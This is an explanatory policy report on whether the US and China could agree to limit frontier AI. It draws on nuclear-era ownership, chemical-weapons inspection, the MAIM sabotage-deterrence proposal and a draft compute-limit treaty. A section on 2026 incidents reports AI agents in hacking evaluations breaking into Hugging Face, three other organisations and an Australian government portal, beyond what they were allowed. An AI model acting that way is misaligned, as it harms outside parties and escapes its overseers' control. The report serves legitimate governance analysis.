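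The countries outside a two-power agreement have the most to lose from restrictions. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes Indian businesses that build on Chinese models and now face uncertainty about future releases. Published models are useful to them because nobody can recall them, so Washington can't switch them off as it effectively switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Non-nuclear states had a similar worry about access during the NPT negotiations, and the treaty promised them help with peaceful nuclear energy. An agreement that stopped publication of the strongest models would probably have to offer other countries something comparable, such as guaranteed access to closed models, and those countries would have to trust the two powers not to withdraw that access.

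## What changes when companies, not governments, own the technology?

In 1946 the US government owned all the bomb material in the country and every large plant that could make it, whereas in 2026 private companies owned the leading American AI models and most of the data centres that ran them. The US government could still make an agreement with China, because governments often bind companies by law, and international inspectors already visit private chemical plants under a treaty. But a government can reliably promise only what it can enforce, and by December 2026 the United States had few binding rules for its AI developers.

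### The monopoly of 1946

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned private ownership of plants for producing fissionable material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, became the owner of all other plants. The Commission also took ownership of all fissionable material in the country and compensated its previous owners. Companies could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell or export it.

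The president decided each year how much fissionable material the Commission would produce. If Truman had agreed with Stalin to limit production, he could have complied by approving a smaller amount.

Companies still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. Congress required these contractors to report to the Atomic Energy Commission, accept frequent inspections, follow the Commission's security rules and get its permission before subcontracting. DuPont, which had built Hanford, gave up the contract in 1946, but the government kept the reactors and the plutonium.

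Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 by letting companies own reactors under licence, although the government kept title to the fuel, according to notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. Private ownership of the fuel became legal in August 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Lyndon Johnson (1964) said the old rule no longer suited a growing civilian industry and promised that the government would keep the control it needed.

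The United States signed the NPT in 1968 and SALT I in 1972, when American companies could already own reactors and fuel. This weakens the claim that a nuclear-style bargain requires the state to own the whole technology. But the government still owned all the warheads, and it licensed the civilian plants and materials that could help make them. AI lacks such a clear line between civilian and military uses.

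### Who pays for frontier AI

American AI is being built with private money, unlike the American bomb, which the government funded. The investment and public spending figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The capital spending plans come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an investor's tally of company announcements.

| Spending | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
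| US government grants, contracts and similar awards for AI | 2024 | $5.9 billion |
| Private investment in American AI companies | 2024 | $110 billion |
| Private investment in American AI companies | 2025 | $286 billion |
| Private investment in Chinese AI companies | 2025 | $12 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft and Meta | 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion |

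The rows overlap, because AI companies spend much of their investors' money on computing power from the companies in the last row. That row also includes spending on warehouses and data centres with other uses. The public figure comes from published award records, which would miss secret programmes. These problems are too small to explain the gap between public and private spending. The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Financial Times* figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Stanford HAI finds that the US government spent about a tenth as much on AI in the twelve years to 2024.

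China's private investment figure understates what the country spends on AI. State-backed investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which gives Beijing a financial hold on the industry that Washington lacks. Still, most of China's leading developers are companies with their own customers and investors.

### Companies decide what to release

Managers at a frontier AI company decide when a model is ready, who may use it and whether to publish its weights. Gibbons compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. She argues that in both cases one person can make a decision that harms millions, although the harm from AI would come later, when people misuse a model the company has released. Some members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to order a nuclear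 first strike, and some other nuclear-armed states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

Her comparison is a fair warning about concentrated power, but a company head faces more checks than a president with the launch codes. Directors and regulators can intervene before a release, and sometimes after it. In June 2026, for example, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two models. The bigger difficulty for an agreement between governments is that the company head who makes the decision has not signed it.

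Companies also try to control what governments do with their models. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk even while its Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. When DuPont stopped running Hanford, the government could hire General Electric to run the same reactors. A government in a dispute with an AI company can also look for another supplier, but it can't have the new supplier run the same model.

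### Who knew about the 2026 break-ins

Leading AI laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, and Segal warns that this may leave governments unprepared for sudden advances. Several incidents in 2026 suggest that the companies themselves can be slow to learn what their models have done.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably been responsible. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

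The Australian government waited much longer, until September, to be informed that an AI agent had reached non-public files on one of its portals in June. Anthropic also took months to disclose some of its incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, it announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* counts four such cases at Anthropic and notes that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. All these accounts depend at least partly on what companies noticed and chose to reveal, so the true number of incidents may be higher.

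Delays like these would strain a two-power agreement. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have traced the attack to American servers several days before anyone in Washington could say whether it was deliberate. In September the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents, but officials can use it to share only what they know.

State ownership wouldn't necessarily lead to faster disclosure. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet weapons plant in the Urals, and Moscow did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face attack within seven weeks. Ownership mostly affects whether a developer's own government knows. Other governments depend on the owner's willingness to tell them, whether it is a company or a state.

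### Rivals at home and investors abroad

An agreement between Washington and Beijing might end the race between the two governments, but companies within each country would still compete over whatever the agreement allowed. American weapons laboratories also competed. Livermore was founded in 1952 partly as a rival to Los Alamos, but the government paid for both and could close either.

AI companies find it harder to stop because they are spending more cash than they bring in. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more on capital projects than their operations generated. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $36.4 billion. To help pay for the expansion, Alphabet has planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. A company that has raised money to build data centres needs paying customers to fill them, and a better model is one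 way to attract customers.

Investors could also slow the race without a treaty. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in October after reporting slower growth in advertising, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). But Alphabet kept its spending plan, and so did Amazon, whose shares also fell.

The American plutonium plant at Hanford had no foreign shareholders, but some investors in AI are from neither the United States nor China. Stargate, a venture to build AI data centres in the United States, includes SoftBank, which is Japanese, and MGX, which is from Abu Dhabi. Its partners plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. OpenAI has also made Stargate partnerships in countries including Britain, India, Norway and South Korea. A limit on AI agreed between Washington and Beijing could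 cost these investors money and leave foreign customers with a worse service. Their governments would have reason to object, or to ask for a place in the negotiations.

### Can governments bind the companies?

Governments can control a technology they don't own by licensing it, inspecting it and punishing companies that break the rules. The European Union has some of the strongest powers of this kind over AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and order its developer to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

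The strictest duties apply to developers of models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. They must assess serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is above that threshold and DeepSeek-R1 is below it.

Europe can impose these rules on American and Chinese developers because they want to sell there. This also limits the rules, because a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only in its American offices may never put it on the European market. The Commission could use fines to make a developer change its behaviour in Europe, but it can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas.

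In the United States, states have regulated AI developers before Congress. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets the usual deadline at 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers.

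These laws would give officials more information, though perhaps not about the incidents of 2026. Most parts of California's definition of a critical incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, so the break-in at Hugging Face may not have counted. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

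The federal government has tried to weaken the state laws without yet replacing them. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge the laws in court. He and his officials followed with a proposed legislative framework and a draft agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants to let stronger state laws stand.

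Binding federal rules are possible but not imminent. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), members of both parties support mandatory risk rules for frontier developers. But Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 while Trump remains president, and the law firm considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain. Congress can learn much without passing a law. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas, and to ask companies how they test models before release.

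### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. All five American developers in the October ranking signed, along with the chip designer Nvidia. The developers agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire an outside auditor and to make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed.

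The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it includes no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and possibly how. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, did not sign it.

The companies have since promised to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have the oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). If they meet these deadlines, the accord may produce better information about frontier models than the government has now. But Trump couldn't use the accord to guarantee American compliance with a treaty, because companies face no penalty under it for breaking their promises. His administration can restrict foreigners' access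 to models through export controls, as it did in June, but that is a different power from limiting what a company trains.

### Beijing's hold over its companies

The Chinese government has stronger means of making companies comply. Segal writes that the Chinese Communist Party is clearly in command, even though its interests sometimes differ from those of the companies. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to start. Ant is one of the eight Chinese developers in the October ranking. Since 2023 companies have also had to submit many generative AI services to the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public.

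This gives each government a different reason to doubt the other's promises. Chinese negotiators could ask how Washington would force an unwilling company to comply, and whether a court would let it. American negotiators would worry less about whether Beijing could order a company to comply than about whether it had done so. In the United States, a breach might come out through a lawsuit, a journalist or an employee protected by California's law. Outsiders have fewer such ways to discover a breach in China, so they would depend more on inspection.

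### Inspecting private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a useful precedent because its inspectors regularly visit private companies. Many of the ingredients for chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so the negotiators could not ban them outright. They sorted chemicals into three schedules by their danger and the extent of their civilian use. Sarin and mustard gas are in Schedule 1, and a member state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, for purposes such as medicine and defensive research. Less dangerous chemicals have higher thresholds.

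| Type of chemical | Example | Declare a site above | Routine inspections above | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | Methanol-based solvents | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |

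A few Schedule 2 chemicals have lower thresholds, as do some of the unscheduled ones.

Companies send declarations to an authority in their own country, which passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection. Before the pandemic the organisation inspected 241 a year, or about one in twenty. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none ever has.

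The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, and each state must pass laws that bind its companies, which can take time. The US Congress passed its law in October 1998, eighteen months after the treaty took effect. The law allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. American chemical manufacturers had supported ratification, partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out. They also had little to lose, since they made their money from plastics, medicines and dyes, not chemical weapons.

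AI companies would have much more to lose from a treaty than chemical companies did from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A treaty that limits frontier models would restrict the product they sell, and they would fear that inspectors might leak their weights or training methods. Chemical companies have trade secrets too, and the Convention lets them shield sensitive equipment and papers from inspectors, but model weights are much easier to copy than a factory. Measuring tonnes of phosgene is also easier than judging what a model can do. The Convention is good evidence that private ownership doesn't rule out international inspection, but weaker evidence that AI companies would accept limits on their models.

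### Taking the technology into public ownership

Washington could try to recreate the conditions of 1946 by nationalising its leading AI developers or merging their work into a state project. One owner would then decide what to train and release. Officials would find out about accidents sooner, and the government could order American laboratories to stop competing with each other. A president could promise Beijing a limit and carry it out, much as Truman could have cut plutonium production.

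The cost would be far higher than in 1946, when the government already owned most of what it needed. The US Constitution requires compensation for private property taken for public use. Alphabet's October loss of nearly $500 billion was 13 per cent of its value, which implies the company was still worth about $3.3 trillion. Buying all of it would cost nearly half the federal government's annual spending. The government would want only part of Alphabet, but it would also have to buy parts of several other companies and then keep paying for new chips.

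A president would probably also need legislation from Congress. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without it.

A secret state project might drive away the people who build the models. The United States attracts many of the best AI researchers from abroad, and China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, according to Segal. Such a project would probably exclude many of them. It could also hurt businesses that use AI. In the nuclear case, Congress ended the ban on private reactors after eight years to develop civilian nuclear power, and according to Johnson, the most substantial progress in generating electricity from reactors came after that change.

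Public ownership would not solve the problem of sole authority either. The president, who already has the power to launch nuclear weapons, would also gain the power that company heads have now. Public ownership also would not affect published weights or developers in other countries. Beijing might treat an American state project as a weapons programme and respond with its own.

Nobody in the US government has gone this far. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Officials compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project, but it left the companies in private hands. In October 2026, he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according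 to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

Copying the conditions that Congress set for nuclear contractors would be cheaper than copying the state monopoly as well. Congress could require frontier developers to hold a licence, report regularly to a federal agency, admit its inspectors and follow its security rules. It did something similar for reactors in 1954, when it replaced public ownership with licensing. The companies that signed the September accord have already agreed to voluntary inspections, but by auditors they choose themselves.

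## How far can an agreement between Washington and Beijing go?

An agreement between the United States and China could in principle halt work on more powerful AI almost everywhere for a year or two, because nearly all the leading developers and most of the world's AI computing power fall under one government or the other. By the end of November 2026, the two governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks, and they had a spoken understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, but none of these limits what anyone may build.

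The gap exists mostly because the US government believes it is winning and doesn't want to slow down, and because the two sides have no way of checking on each other that both would accept.

### The case for starting with two

A core agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover nearly all the leading AI developers, an advantage that doesn't depend on any likeness between AI and the bomb. Thirteen of the fourteen developers in the October ranking had their headquarters in the United States or China, and in May 2025 the two countries had about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters. Each government can pass laws that bind its own developers. No other pair of governments could regulate so much of the industry, and a larger conference would include many states with no leading developer to restrain.

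Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate how long other developers would take to catch up if the leaders stopped. If the United States stopped alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but Epoch AI's figures are similar: Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and France's Mistral was about sixteen months behind the leader at the end of 2025. By either set of figures, China's signature would add more time than America's, and the two countries would have a year or more to bring in everyone else.

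An agreement between Washington and Beijing could draw in other countries roughly as the NPT did. Washington and Moscow agreed on a draft first, and most of the treaty's 191 members joined after it took effect. With AI, the United States could refuse chips and cloud computing to countries that stayed out, and China could withhold its newest models from them. But the NPT also shows the limits of joint pressure. France stayed out until 1992, although both superpowers supported the treaty, and France now hosts the only developer in the October ranking that neither Washington nor Beijing controls.

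In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues for a new détente built on AI arms control. He wants Washington and Beijing to use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to stop the spread of models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. He also proposes that the AI companies make a binding agreement among themselves to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

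Ferguson's main worry is a war over Taiwan. China has no equivalent of Mythos, so its leaders might fear an American cyberattack and act first. They could try to take control of TSMC's factories on the island, which make the chips behind the American lead. He suggests they might be able to do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving Washington to decide whether to resist by force.

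The Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its nuclear arsenal until it had caught up. Ferguson thinks China should nonetheless want to negotiate now, because being behind makes it vulnerable. His argument is only partly convincing, since a weaker power has as good a reason to refuse a deal that would keep it weaker as it has to want its rival restrained. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and Stalin responded by building a bomb.

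By 1972 neither superpower could escape destruction by striking first, so more missile launchers would have given either side little advantage, and both could accept a freeze on them. It is much less clear that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other's AI in the same way, and a government that still hopes for a decisive lead will not want a freeze. One well-known proposal is based on the claim that this mutual vulnerability already exists.

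### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes an AI version of nuclear deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They worry about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

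Under MAIM, any state that can sabotage AI projects deters others from trying to dominate the world with AI. In practice this mostly means the United States and China deterring each other. A rival that built a superintelligence would have everyone else at its mercy if it controlled the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. A government would therefore have a reason to stop a rival's project whether or not it expected the rival to keep control of it.

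On this account, the most alarming project would be one that handed AI research over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and rivals might have no time to respond.

The threat escalates in steps. A government would begin with espionage, then turn to covert sabotage, such as paying an insider to corrupt the training data or hacking chips so that they fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would rarely be necessary. They also think a state could not easily protect itself. A large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build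 as an ordinary one, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

For this to work, each side would need to know where the other's large projects are, and whether a data centre is training a dangerous new system or just answering customers' questions. Intelligence agencies could learn some of this by hacking developers' phones and office messages. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to also demand inspections under threat of sabotage, perhaps by AI systems that examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies.

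Each government would also have to make clear what it would attack and in what order, so that the other didn't mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Both should build their data centres far from cities, and they might also promise not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to restrict missile defences.

A large part of MAIM's appeal is that it can begin without a treaty. But under MAIM, governments threaten to respond to something that hasn't happened yet, rather than to an attack that everyone can see, as in nuclear deterrence. To see why this matters, suppose a government believes there is a probability q that a rival's project will soon cause it a loss of D. An attack would stop the project with probability s and bring losses of C, including those expected from retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if q × s × D is greater than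 C, which means q must be greater than C/(sD).

If D is 100 times as large as C and sabotage works half the time, the government should attack whenever q is above 2 per cent. A government that took the danger as seriously as Hendrycks and colleagues do might attack on slight suspicion, and could easily hit a harmless project. But if retaliation might lead to nuclear war, C could be almost as large as D. The government should not attack if C is more than half of D, at the same 50 per cent chance of success, even if it is certain that the project is dangerous. The threat of sabotage can deter dangerous projects without putting ordinary ones at risk only if governments can tell the two apart and the likely retaliation is neither too mild nor too severe.

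According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, governments probably could not tell a superintelligence from a less capable system. In 1949 British and American aircraft detected the Soviet bomb test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior American officials did not want to believe it. The first superintelligence will leave no comparable physical evidence, and people may realise only gradually that a system has passed the threshold. Washington was already surprised in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.

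Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a government needs to detect only the attempt, and that satellites can detect a data centre large enough for it. But satellite images don't show what the chips inside are doing. Even OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less evidence.

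*Against racing to AGI* adds that better security could make the standoff more dangerous. If developers learned to resist hacking and sabotage, those early steps of escalation would stop working, and a government would have only missile strikes left to threaten.

The historical examples are also weaker than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Bertrand Russell's proposal to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. The United States carried out neither. Israel and the United States did bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

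Sabotage also can't undo a model's public release. Hendrycks and colleagues leave that problem to other parts of their strategy, such as preventing chip smuggling and protecting weights from theft. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they think it would postpone superintelligence, make some losses of control less likely and discourage attempts at dominance. It would also give both governments a reason to accept inspections, which could lead to a treaty.

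### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a halt would forbid, and that each side would continue in secret if nobody could check. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty intended to address the second problem. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to control it, but people could still use most existing models.

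Since nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the draft limits computing power instead.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors on site both consent |
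| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without a report |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only at a declared site open to inspectors |

The upper limit is about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 in 2023. The limit on clusters is meant to make it hard to break the other rules in secret. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full speed, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

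Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, gather them at declared sites and register them. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters with the help of sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad.

These limits would soon weaken if research continued. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute as a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations, so at that rate such a run could match R1 about 15 months after its release. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient or lead to superintelligence by another path. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors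 in some organisations.

The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to track, but that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that intelligence agencies might miss a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers.

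### How the draft treats everyone else

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the treaty. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that carries out inspections. Other powerful states might join the council later.

States outside the treaty would have no right to large AI clusters or the machines that make advanced chips, and members would refuse to sell them either one. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. Members would agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which it accepts nuclear inspections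 without being a party to the NPT.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before leaving. This is much stricter than the NPT, which North Korea left with its nuclear plants intact.

The bargain is fairer than the NPT in that the United States and China would obey the same training limits as everyone else, whereas the nuclear powers kept their weapons while asking others to go without. But it is less fair in how it can be amended. The council could change the treaty by agreement among its own members, so two governments could later rewrite what other states had signed. Amendments to the NPT need the support of a majority of its members and bind only the states that ratify them.

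The draft also revives two disputes from 1946. One is over the veto. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The council also decides whether anyone has broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both powers run their own intelligence operations and act alone in an emergency. As Acheson and Lippmann said of Baruch's plan, a veto matters little once a great power has decided to cheat. But if enforcement finally depends on one nuclear power's willingness to attack another, the treaty has the same weakness as MAIM.

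The other dispute is about transparency and security. A register of every large cluster is also a list of targets, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering chips at known sites makes them easier to disable. Revealing targets is less of a problem than it was for Stalin, because both countries would register at the same time and intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are. The register would still worry whichever side was more afraid of an attack.

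Whether anyone should want such a treaty is a separate question. The draft shares its premise with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book spends far less space showing that a treaty is the best remedy, or that governments must adopt one now, than it spends on the danger. The treaty's drafters admit that it would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry, end the American lead and create some new opportunities for authoritarian surveillance. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable, but a government that put the chance at one in a thousand would probably not accept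 them.

### Would China cheat?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, rejects all such agreements. Dodge and Hochberg say China proposes controls because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down, and because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, whereas the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it.

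They also think that inspectors would have nothing useful to inspect, because the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a fraudulent email without any visible change. They propose that the United States instead deny China advanced chips, software and expertise, and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

The suspicion about cheating has some historical basis. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a large secret programme to make them. But that treaty had no inspections, and under the INF Treaty, which had them, both governments destroyed the missiles it banned. This record supports demanding good verification and doesn't show that it is impossible.

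Dodge and Hochberg's objection to verification is stronger against some agreements than others. An inspector can't easily tell whether a model is writing briefs or fraudulent emails, so a ban on harmful uses would be very hard to check. The draft treaty counts chips and training runs instead. Dodge and Hochberg say that limits on computing power can't be inspected either, yet their own plan to deny China chips also requires officials to know where the chips are. They acknowledge that smuggling and rented cloud computing already undermine those controls. If that is the problem, it makes their plan harder too. (They also disclose that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, largely wrote the part of their paper that contains the argument about verification. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is odd to find it in a paper on keeping AI in the right hands.)

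### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not say how either country would prove it was doing so, and the wording covers the decision but not the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

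The next step came almost two years later, with Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Before the visit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and other officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to an essay in War on the Rocks (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China said, more vaguely, that the two countries could continue talking about AI's risks and benefits and prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

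The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November. Reuters and Voice of America reports on the leaders' meeting that month do not mention whether the round took place.

That meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced the most specific understanding on military AI so far. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, gives Bessent's account from the following day. He said the two presidents had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. The first statement would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not.

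No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This Chinese account is compatible with what Bessent said, but it doesn't mention military operations. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

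Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on moderate safety regulations. He gave no details of either. An understanding that exists only in one side's television interview would be hard to invoke in a crisis, because the other side could reasonably say it had agreed to something else.

### Confidence-building, not arms control

War on the Rocks classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help each country understand its rival and make an accidental war less likely. It argues that they are not arms control, since they restrain neither country's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement. The Shenzhen understanding, a promise about conduct that neither side can check, is also a confidence-building measure.

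Such measures can still be useful. The United States used the 1963 hotline during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misjudging its intentions. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships at sea. In 1987 they set up centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Barack Obama used the link between the centres in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election.

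A state can also easily abandon a voluntary measure. In 2023, the year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. War on the Rocks also warns that diplomats may come to value the talks for their own sake and lose sight of their goal.

Nevertheless, AI has already created the kind of danger that hotlines are for. The same essay says that Washington and Beijing came close to fighting each other in spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, because of an intelligence report that AI had generated and that turned out to be false. It also says that some language models, including one of DeepSeek's, have tended to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. The 2024 promise wouldn't prevent an officer from relying on such a model for advice, because the officer would still formally control the decision.

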